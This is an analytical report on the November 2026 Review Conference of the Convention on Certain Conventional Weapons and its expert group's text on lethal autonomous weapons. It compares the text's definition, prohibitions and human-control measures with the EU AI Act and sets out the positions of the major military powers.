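The expert group held formal meetings on its mandate for only ten days a year over three years, besides many informal consultations. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text at the group's second session in 2024 as a synthesis of states' proposals. The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. He gave this account at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that month, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

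The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and covers human judgement, accountability and risk reduction. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result". The Austrian delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The delegate said the outcome was well below Austria's expectations but still a solid enough basis for a treaty. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

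In its report, the group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the text, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The second recommendation left the main dispute exactly where it was. The preparatory meeting showed how far apart governments still were on it:

- Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of deliberation would settle nothing.
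- Russia welcomed the text and wanted the group to continue, but as a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.
- The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the consensus.
- China supported the further development of rules within the convention and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all.

None of these four delegations mentioned civilian AI bans when speaking about the next mandate, although Article 5 of the AI Act had by then applied for nineteen months. Austria, an EU member that wants a treaty, had good reason to cite the bans if it thought they would persuade anyone, but it appealed instead to the speed of technical change, the need for legal clarity and the call by Guterres and the ICRC. Four short statements are a small sample, and delegates may have used the argument elsewhere, but the record so far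 contains no sign that the civilian precedent worked as an argument in Geneva.

### Sixteen to twenty-one November 2026

The CCW's parties had already cut back their formal meetings. Their annual meeting took three days in 2024. In 2025 they cut it to one day, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that it lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate, approved the report and set the dates for 2026. The Review Conference therefore had one week to settle a question that governments had scarcely debated at that level for two years.

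Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Kommersant reports that they wanted the parties to adopt a protocol within a year. A Russian analyst told the newspaper that the United States had proposed non-binding recommendations instead of a treaty.

Some states may also have held intermediate positions. HeadTopics' unsigned article *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* claims that Washington wanted any negotiations to run for five years and that France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures. Both details are plausible, but the article also reported a collapse of the talks that did not happen, so neither is reliable without confirmation.

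When the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute about observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. An AFP report republished by HeadTopics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, adds that Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, take part in the debate. As a result, delegates could meet only informally and behind closed doors for much of the week.

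This kept out the organisations that had pushed hardest for a treaty, and it used up time. The EU's exclusion also matters for the question of precedent, because the body that had enacted the best-known civilian AI bans could not address the conference as a whole during those sessions, though its member states could speak for themselves.

Negotiators were still arguing over a draft on Friday evening, when the conference should have ended, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments. One diplomat thought positions were converging, while another found them "very, very entrenched".

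AFP and Reuters saw a draft that evening and described it differently. According to AFP, as relayed by HeadTopics, the draft would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to codify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and new rules might follow where appropriate. Reuters stressed that the draft put off binding rules and asked states only to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures".

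The accounts are compatible if both agencies saw much the same text, because a protocol that restated existing law would be binding in form but would add few obligations, and any real prohibition would have to wait for the later stage. The draft may also have changed between the two readings, as drafts often do on the last night of a conference. Either way, delegates were apparently still discussing negotiations on a protocol a few hours before the end.

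The conference finished after four on Saturday morning. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. He explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "elaborate" (AFP's final report, carried by The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

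According to Anews, the expert group's new mandate means it may develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend what legal form it should take, including a binding protocol. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons states can forbid under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. That is close to the two-tier approach the ICRC favours, although his description does not commit any government to it.

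### How much weaker is "elaborate"?

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a binding result, although press coverage concentrated on the change of verb. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the committee's text as a binding treaty.

That committee knew from the start that it was drafting a convention, whereas the expert group knows only that it is working on an "instrument", which may not be binding. If AFP's account of the Friday draft is accurate, replacing "protocol" with "instrument" was therefore a larger concession than changing the verb. The verb still had some value to the governments that objected. A state that has agreed to negotiate comes under pressure to explain why it will not conclude an agreement, while one that has agreed to elaborate can say it kept its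 promise once a draft is finished.

The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", but for "possible measures". Governments have now used it for an international instrument and given the group two years instead of ten days. This is an advance on 2021, but it was a defeat for the seven states that came to Geneva to open treaty negotiations.

### Who blocked the negotiations?

Press accounts disagree about which countries objected, partly because delegations objected to different things. The reports name only Russia as objecting over the observers and the agenda. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), another Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and Kommersant adds that Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan were sceptical of them. Thöni said "some countries" objected to the word "negotiate" but did not identify them. Yeni Şafak, relaying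 the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also refers only to some delegations.

On the last night, an anonymous diplomat told AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Judging by the reports, the diplomat almost certainly meant Russia. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said the same night that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind the Russians.

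Both can be right, because when one delegation is already holding up a decision, others that dislike it have no need to speak. Their silence does not prove that they would have accepted the decision. The clearest case is the United States, which had voted against the 2025 resolution and, by Kommersant's account, arrived with a non-binding alternative. A more cooperative Russia would therefore not necessarily have produced a negotiating mandate, and might only have forced the United States to object openly.

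The four states that Human Rights Watch blamed in 2021 were India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Reports from November 2026 list all of them as opponents except India, which had voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2023. India's position may have softened, or reporters may have had more conspicuous opponents to write about.

### Reactions to the outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that it fell short of what Guterres had wanted but stressed that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, she described the result as a glass half full or half empty. She also regretted that the procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules, at a time of growing civilian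 casualties.

The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and called the conference a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots described the new mandate as "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, complained that governments had put the problem off for another two years. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

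Nearly everyone agrees on what governments decided, and the dispute is over how much harm waiting does. Nakamitsu and Thöni, who both had a professional interest in the conference's success, compared the new mandate with no agreement at all. It looks good by that comparison, because the expert group's previous mandate was ending and the parties could have left Geneva with no body to continue the work.

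Campaigners compared the pace of the talks with the pace at which armies are acquiring the weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, pointed out that autonomous technology is already in use on the battlefield and that delay puts civilians at risk. Meyer, whose country had wanted negotiations, also complained that diplomats were slow. If the ICRC is right that prevention works best before a weapon spreads, delay over the next two years could do more harm than delay over the previous two. Nobody quoted in the reports answered that point directly.

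### Stalled on status, moving on substance

The talks are stalled over the legal status of any result. They have created no new legal obligation for any state, and no mandate since 2013 has committed governments to creating one. The 2023 formula postponed this dispute for three years by leaving the nature of the instrument open, and the decision of November 2026 postpones it again. At the end of the new mandate, the expert group will have to recommend a legal status by consensus, which will require the agreement of the governments that refused to settle the matter in Geneva.

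The talks have made progress on almost everything else. In 2014 governments were asking experts what an autonomous weapon was. They now have an agreed description of one, a text on how humans should control it, and an instruction to turn their work into an instrument. Within a year, the number of states that say they are ready to negotiate rose from 42 to more than 70. Any party could have blocked this work, so even Russia and the United States must have found it tolerable, at least while it remained non-binding.

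The fourth premise of the argument against relying on the civilian bans, that twelve years of talks have produced no binding instrument, is therefore true but imprecise. Governments have been willing to discuss limits on military AI and able to agree on wording for them. They have mainly resisted turning agreed text into a legal duty. The guiding principles of 2019, the elements of 2026 and the new mandate all stop just short of imposing one.

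## How much of the 2026 text resembles civilian AI rules?

The set of elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 has much in common with the AI Act's rules for risky systems and very little with its bans. Both texts deal with human oversight, testing and biased data. But the Geneva prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict, and most of the shared measures appeared in military documents before the EU had an AI law. Delegations also don't seem to have used the civilian bans as an argument.

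### A definition that turns on capability

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, follows the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The word "lethal" hardly narrows the category, because the draft also covers systems that only injure people or damage objects. A weapon stays in the category even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand.

Governments were still arguing about this definition in the final week. On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood it. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. Neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to define the weapons in those terms.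 A manufacturer therefore can't exempt a drone by selling it as remote-controlled if it also has a mode in which it picks its own targets.

The Geneva text defines autonomous weapons by capability, which is closer to the proposed bans on frontier AI than to the AI Act, which mostly regulates purposes and practices. But only the definition is based on capability, and the text's remaining prohibitions are on use.

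### Prohibitions that mostly restate the law of war

The December draft contained four prohibitions. One forbade the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. Using any weapon of this kind is already illegal, whether or not it is autonomous. Another forbade making civilians or civilian objects the target of an attack, which is already a central rule of humanitarian law and also applies to all weapons.

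A third prohibition has more to do with autonomy. It forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of the attack. Even the ICRC, which wants new law, describes this rule in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. A weapon that fails the test was probably already illegal to use, but the rule is still useful because it gives military lawyers a specific question to ask about a weapon that behaves differently in different surroundings.

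The remaining prohibition went beyond use. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, except for small numbers kept for training and developing countermeasures. This paragraph would have added the most to existing law, since humanitarian law mainly governs how parties fight. The chair deleted it the day before the group adopted the text.

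A post on Articles of War, a military law blog at the US academy at West Point, concludes that the final report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. According to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the ICRC told the March session that the text should also clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and set out extra measures for the particular problems these weapons raise. Some delegations opposed terms such as "human control" because they do not appear in existing law. Pakistan replied that states should instead ask whether a safeguard deals with the problems of this century.

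Whether a rule is new also depends on the state. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed rules on indiscriminate attacks and requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. Türkiye, the United States, India and Israel have not joined it. A sentence that repeats the protocol could therefore be a new commitment for them, unless the same rule already binds them as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

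Türkiye addressed this point at length on 4 September, in a statement it asked the chair to put on the record. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create new obligations nor expand existing ones. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as referring only to duties that a particular state already has. It does not accept that the passages using "must" describe settled customary law.

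In its statement, Türkiye also argues that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require a person to direct the weapon constantly in every phase of its use. On this reading, a weapon may still act autonomously within limits that a human has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself. Türkiye also holds that the text does not affect research or industry and does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

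These reservations are one government's and don't change the text for anyone else, but they show that a government could let the text through while thinking it had accepted very little. If Türkiye is right about the word "must", the group reached consensus on the prohibitions because they changed nothing.

### Human control, testing and responsibility

The parts that go beyond a restatement mostly cover how armies should manage these weapons. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it. A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a human should assess the legal obligations. Commanders should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the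 mission. Users should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

The phrase "human control" was the most contested part. Varella reports that the United States refused to accept it in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations found too weak. On 1 September a Human Rights Watch representative urged governments to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Three days later Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment", and according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch used the same words when he presented the adopted text to a preparatory meeting. The compromise apparently kept both nouns but applied "human" only to "judgment". A government that dislikes human control could therefore read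 "control" as including control by software.

Another group of measures covers a weapon from design to deployment. States should review whether the weapon is legal, and do so again if they significantly modify its targeting functions. They should test it in realistic simulations and train the people who use it. They should reduce bias in the system and its data, as well as automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The July 2026 draft added wording on testing in variable environments and called for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

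The December draft said that states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked for that phrase to be deleted because the campaign wanted a treaty to require the measures. With the phrase in place, an army that skipped realistic testing would not break any rule in this part of the text, though it might break another rule if the weapon then hit civilians.

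The last part, on responsibility, repeats the 2019 principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The December draft also required states to prevent and suppress violations and to have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, in den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that he had reworded the accountability provisions to allow for states' different obligations and to avoid interfering in their internal affairs.

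### What governments cut

By July the drafters had dropped a limit on targets from the December draft, which would have restricted autonomous weapons to a defined area and to military objects. The ICRC wanted the limit restored in a stricter form, allowing only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through the way an army uses them, and that can change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon programmed to attack the bus while it carried soldiers could kill civilians after the soldiers had left.

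The deletion of the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer came later and attracted more comment. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it implied a treaty, but that the weaker "should" might make existing obligations look optional. He therefore removed the paragraph and said it could become part of future negotiations.

On this account, the text also lost some of its substance because governments disagreed over its legal status. In a treaty, "shall" would have been the normal word. Some objections may have been about more than wording, since a government with an arms industry might use a drafting problem to remove a paragraph it already disliked. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected later work to solve the problem. Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons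 end up with the wrong users.

Even a smaller edit that day showed how carefully delegations guarded against new commitments. The December draft stated that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". In den Bosch removed the reference to technology because some rules apply only to particular kinds of weapon.

Switzerland called the 3 September version the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. The last-minute changes that Austria complained about followed within a day or so. The group officially finished on 4 September, but the chair had suggested stopping the clock, and delegates continued until the early hours of the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down". Three days before the end, the organisation had told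 governments that anything weaker than the draft then under discussion would undo their progress.

### A drone, an area and two hours

Suppose a drone's crew sets it to attack any armoured vehicle inside a marked area for the next two hours, and then does not intervene. The drone searches the ground, compares what its sensors detect with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, and dives at the first match.

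This drone is an autonomous weapon under the text. Its crew has chosen a class of targets, but the drone selects which vehicle to hit, and the 4 September statement by the chair, in den Bosch, places that kind of system inside the definition. He distinguished it from an attack on a "specific group of targets" that the personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation. A drone that could only follow six tanks its crew had already identified would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. His emphasis on capability suggests that the more capable drone would still count if its crew sent it after those six tanks, but he didn't discuss that case.

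An ordinary explosive warhead does not cause unnecessary suffering in the legal sense, and nobody is aiming at civilians, so the prohibitions allow the mission if the commander can anticipate and limit the drone's effects. That may be fairly easy in open country where only the enemy army operates. In a town, the armoured vehicles could include police vans, bank vans and military ambulances, and humanitarian law protects the ambulances even during a battle. If the sensors cannot tell the vehicles apart, the commander does not know what the drone will attack, and both the text and the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks forbid its use.

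A commander also has to judge before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That is difficult here because the judgement has to cover every attack the drone might make over two hours. It would be out of date if a column of refugees entered the area after ninety minutes.

The control measures help with this problem. The crew has already limited the type of target, the area and the duration. It could also shorten the mission, or keep watch and call the drone back. But the December draft offered deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, so a drone that nobody could recall might also satisfy it by destroying itself after two hours. The crew's unit should have tested the drone against mud, smoke and decoys, and checked that the training images included the vehicles it would actually meet. If the drone still hits a bank van, the state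 should investigate, and the commander remains responsible even if the software made the mistake.

None of the provisions that governments dropped would have stopped this mission. Tanks are military objectives by nature, so the old limit on targets would have allowed it. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully. This drone can be used lawfully in open country, so its maker could have kept selling it. Even the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would probably not apply, because the drone targets vehicles, although its attack would kill the crew.

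### The text beside the AI Act

The Geneva text has most in common with the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or border control. These requirements cover more systems than the Act's bans and take effect later. The table compares the drafts of December 2025 and July 2026 with the Act.

| Subject | Geneva drafts | AI Act | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
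| Human oversight | Human judgement and control suited to the context; a way to deactivate the weapon | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems | Close in wording |
| Automation bias | States should reduce it as far as possible | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it | Close |
| Biased data | States should prevent and reduce unintended bias | Providers must examine training data for bias and reduce it | Close |
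| Testing | Realistic simulations of operational environments | Tests against defined measures before sale | Close |
| Traceability and explanation | Systems should be traceable and explainable | Automatic logs; enough information for users to interpret results | Close |
| Later changes | New legal review after significant modifications | New assessment after substantial modifications | Close in method |
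| Incidents | The state investigates internally | Providers report serious incidents to an authority | Partial |
| Manufacture and sale | Paragraph deleted in September 2026 | Most Article 5 bans cover sale as well as use | None after the deletion |
| Banned uses | Uses that humanitarian law mostly forbids already | Social scoring, biometric sorting by race or religion, and others | None |

Nearly all the overlap is in risk management. None of the Geneva prohibitions covers the same conduct as a ban in Article 5. The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer came closest to Article 5 in form, because it would have restricted the supply of certain weapons as well as their use.

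Some similar phrases also mean different things in the two texts. For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, the AI Act normally requires two trained people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for police and border authorities where the law considers this disproportionate. The Geneva text covers weapons that attack without anyone confirming the target, so human oversight mostly consists of limits a commander sets in advance and a possibility of stopping the weapon later. The Act also relies on outside authorities that can impose fines, whereas under the Geneva text each state reviews and investigates itself.

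The close matches are weak evidence of borrowing, because armed forces already had such rules of their own. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required realistic testing and interfaces that trained operators could readily understand. The principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, included risk assessment throughout the design, testing and deployment of weapons.

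The call for traceable and explainable systems is the most interesting match, because it is missing from the December draft but appears in the July one, long after the AI Act's publication. Mexico's delegate welcomed the new terms on 2 September, according to the session transcript (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026). These terms are common in both civilian and military AI policy. The Pentagon included traceability and reliability in its ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO's 2021 principles include explainability and the reduction of bias. A drafter who wanted to persuade defence ministries would more naturally have taken the words from these military principles.

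When the chair presented his revision on 3 September, he traced two provisions to sources within the convention. He took one from the preamble of the CCW and said the other, in the section on the human role, followed the expert group's 2023 report, which had already recommended limits on targets, duration and area. Two examples don't show where the other provisions came from, but the chair was looking for language that 128 governments would accept, so he had good reason to prefer wording they had accepted before.

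### Weapons that target people

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people was the strongest candidate for a prohibition with the same aim as Article 5, but it did not make it into the text. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots all want such a ban. The ICRC's proposed wording from August 2026 would prohibit the development and use of weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as weapons whose target profile represents a person in some other way.

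The ICRC gives three reasons. First, the weapon would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, so the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of illegal killings. Second, governments might start using it in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals might acquire it. The UN human rights office shares this last concern, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

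Human Rights Watch puts more weight on rights and discrimination. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), its joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability for violations of human rights and humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch also wanted the Geneva text to refer expressly to human rights law. On 1 September it welcomed the phrase "applicable international law", which left room for human rights law. Later that month, in den Bosch summarised the adopted text and spoke of international law "applicable in armed conflict". This may be narrower, though human rights also apply during war, as Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* points out.

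The rights-based argument clearly resembles the reasoning behind Article 5's bans on biometric sorting and on predicting crime from a personality profile. In both cases, a machine classifies people by measured characteristics, and they may be harmed without anyone having considered them as individuals. An autonomous weapon that recognises "enemy fighters" by their clothing, movements or build classifies people in a similar way, but then kills them. Malawi made almost the same argument when, according to Reaching Critical Will, it warned that algorithms in such weapons would lead to killing driven by hatred of skin colour, gender or race.

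The proposed ban would nevertheless cover different conduct. Article 5 applies to what a machine infers, so a camera that only detects that someone is present doesn't break the rule against sorting people by religion. Under the ICRC's wording, a weapon that fires because a person is present would be illegal even if it used only a pressure sensor and inferred nothing else about them. The closest precedent is the CCW's own protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one that explodes from the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The ICRC evidently extended a weapons rule that was almost thirty years old when the EU's bans took effect.

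The Geneva drafts address discrimination only in the clause on unintended bias. It would cover a weapon that mistakes farmers for fighters because its designers trained it on poor data. It would not obviously apply if a government deliberately built a weapon to select people by ethnic appearance, because that bias would be intended. Humanitarian law would still forbid attacks on the civilians it selected, and human rights law forbids discrimination. But no provision in the drafts bans the sorting itself, as Article 5 of the AI Act does for a shop or a welfare office. Both texts recognise the danger of prejudice in machines, but the drafts treat it as a matter of quality control, whereas the AI Act bans some forms of it.

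Campaigners accepted for the time being that the text would not ban targeting people. Human Rights Watch told governments that they should adopt it and that the ban could wait for treaty negotiations. The group may have judged that no such ban could pass by consensus in four days. But as a result, the proposal closest in purpose to the civilian bans got only limited support from its own supporters while the text was still open.

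### Who cited civilian AI law?

None of the first ten delegations to comment on the revised text on 3 September mentioned the AI Act or any other civilian AI law. They included Austria, France and Portugal, which are EU members, and South Korea, which has its own AI law. Portugal came closest, but its remark weakens the case for civilian law as a useful precedent. Its delegate said that the ethical and legal frameworks for AI in several areas of human activity were lacking or not clear enough, and that this was certainly true of military AI. Article 5 of the AI Act already applied in Portugal when the delegate said this. The delegate concluded that governments should be flexible, since they were not negotiating a treaty.

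Mexico's delegate also made no reference to civilian AI law on 2 September, despite discussing algorithmic bias, realistic testing and explainability, all of which the AI Act covers in detail. The delegate justified legal reviews by their consistency with humanitarian law. Türkiye's long statement of reservations repeatedly mentions humanitarian law but never civilian AI law.

The written record adds little. UNODA lists five working papers for the 2026 sessions, from Egypt, Türkiye, the chair, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association. No EU government submitted one in its own name. In its paper, the ICRC draws on humanitarian and human rights law to argue for a ban on targeting people, and it cites a briefing by the UN human rights office. It does not mention the bans in Article 5, although it could easily have cited them alongside its argument about policing.

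Civilian AI law did come up at the venue, during a lunchtime event on 1 September. The peace organisation PEACEMOMO and the Korean and Geneva offices of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compared the EU's AI Act with South Korea's law to see how governments could put human judgement and control into practice, and what this implied for the weapons talks. The programme listed speakers from the two organisers and Stop Killer Robots, but none from a government. The event's title mentioned "security exceptions", so the organisers were evidently also interested in the limits of the civilian laws.

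The delegations' silence has some innocent explanations. In den Bosch had asked them to keep to a few points, and much of the argument over human control took place in closed consultations. European diplomats may also have avoided the AI Act on purpose, because it excludes military systems. An opponent could easily have replied that the EU would have included armies if it thought such bans suitable for them. That explanation is hardly better for the precedent, since an argument does little to persuade others when its natural supporters prefer not to use it in public.

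Humanitarian law is also more useful for persuading other states. All parties to the CCW accept it in some form, while the AI Act is a European product law that binds only EU members and the companies that deal with them. Quoting the Act would do little to win over Russia, India or the United States.

### What the dates allow

The expert group already had a draft when the civilian bans began to apply in February 2025. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, quotes an early version of the definition. The organisation welcomed it as the product of growing agreement and noted that it broadly matched the ICRC's approach. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists another full draft from 26 November 2024. These versions could not have drawn on any experience of the bans in force.

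The EU published the finished AI Act in July 2024, only two weeks before the first draft of the weapons text appeared. A drafter could have copied the Act's wording in that time, but in den Bosch compiled the draft from proposals that governments had already made.

Only the changes made after February 2025 could therefore show an influence from civilian rules. The definition gained the word "identify", a description of the weapon's components and the chair's explanation of capability, none of which has a counterpart in Article 5. The new terms on traceability and explanation resemble the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, with the military alternatives already mentioned. By contrast, governments removed two of the prohibitions and limits, the restriction to military objects and the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, and left out the ban on targeting people.

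If the civilian bans had made governments more willing to accept prohibitions, we would expect at least one prohibition to appear or grow stronger after February 2025. The opposite happened, but the bans may still have had some effect. In the last months of the mandate, the chair had to satisfy the most reluctant of 128 governments, which would have favoured deletions whatever the EU had done. The United States had also changed its government, and with it its position, just before the bans took effect. European delegations may have resisted the cuts more firmly because of the bans, but the drafts alone don't show whether they did.

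This problem affects the test of arguments less, because a delegate could mention the AI Act at any time after its adoption without anyone's consent. The expert group's next mandate, for 2027 and 2028, will be the first to begin with Article 5 in force, and any European government that thinks its own bans are relevant can say so during those two years.

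## Why do some military powers oppose a treaty?

Governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly say that humanitarian law already covers them, that smarter weapons could spare civilians, and that a definition would cover weapons nobody worries about. These objections are mainly legal or technical, and governments could raise them against rules for many other new weapons. In Geneva, they less often mention the security objection that a treaty would restrain those who obey it while their rivals carry on. That objection helps explain why no treaty mandate followed when the expert group finally agreed on a definition.

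### Five governments, five positions

The United States already opposed a binding treaty before the second Trump administration. In December 2021, State Department official Josh Dorosin repeated that the country opposed a "legally-binding instrument", according to Common Dreams (2021). In March 2023 a spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating one. Joe Biden was president both times, so although the later change of government reversed the American vote in New York, it changed little about American policy on a treaty. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States acknowledged that the expert group's mandate pointed towards producing an instrument, but an instrument need not be binding.

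By September 2026 the American delegation sounded more interested in the work. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, it praised the agreed text and asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups for specific legal or technical problems. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. The delegation did not say whether the result should be binding.

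Russia told the same meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged". It calls human control important for complying with humanitarian law, but wants each state to choose its form. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, lists the measures Russia considers suitable, including limits on targets, area and time, realistic testing, operator training and a way to deactivate the weapon. Most of these also appeared in the Geneva drafts, so Russia objects less to the measures than to an international standard for them.

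India has moved further, at least in tone. It voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2023, but in September 2026 it called the set of elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". It wanted the expert group to continue deliberating and to discuss how governments apply the elements at home, but it did not ask for negotiations.

Israel argued in a 2024 submission that existing law is a sufficient framework for any future use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict. In 2026 it welcomed the agreed text but stressed that it left open what form any result would take. Israel was ready to continue the talks under whatever mandate the parties chose.

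China supports a binding instrument in principle, but the ban it has proposed is narrow. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes a 2022 working paper in which China would prohibit a weapon only if it is lethal, acts without any possibility of human intervention, cannot be terminated, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves in ways people do not control. If a weapon lacks even one of these five traits, China would allow it with "appropriate" human involvement.

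The drone in the earlier example, which searches a marked area for armoured vehicles, lacks at least two of the five traits if its crew can call it back, so China would not prohibit it. A weapon with all five would be of little use to an army, and its indiscriminate effects would already make it illegal. China's proposed ban would therefore require China to give up almost nothing.

China has also been vague about timing. In October 2025 it said it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", which the Lieber Institute takes to mean after agreement on definitions and scope. A month later China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution. In September 2026 it supported further development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. China is more open to new rules than Russia is, but its position lets it decide when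 conditions are mature.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It already requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. Only people can carry out these duties, so on this view the law already demands human judgement. A commander who releases a weapon without any idea what it will hit has broken the law, and a new treaty would at best repeat existing rules.

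The ICRC replies that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". The law requires feasible precautions, for example, but doesn't specify how long a drone may search before someone has to check on it, so two armies could apply the same duty in good faith and set very different limits. In September the ICRC complained that the expert group's final report mostly restated general rules and gave too little direction to the people who develop and use the weapons.

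Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that some governments see an accountability gap because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The United States answers that commanders, operators and the officials who approve a weapon all remain responsible. That position establishes who may be answerable, but it doesn't make it easier to show what a commander should have foreseen when the software did something unusual.

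The United States has conceded part of the ICRC's point. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review a system they have modified. If the law leaves these questions open, the remaining dispute is about who should answer them. The United States would rely on national practice and voluntary exchange, while the ICRC wants common answers in a treaty.

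In September, governments could have confirmed one relevant rule without accepting a treaty: a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The draft text contained this ban and called for predictable and explainable systems, and the ICRC (2026) defended both in its August working paper. According to the ICRC and several delegations, the final text included neither. Brazil considered the ban part of existing law and regretted that the group had not recognised it.

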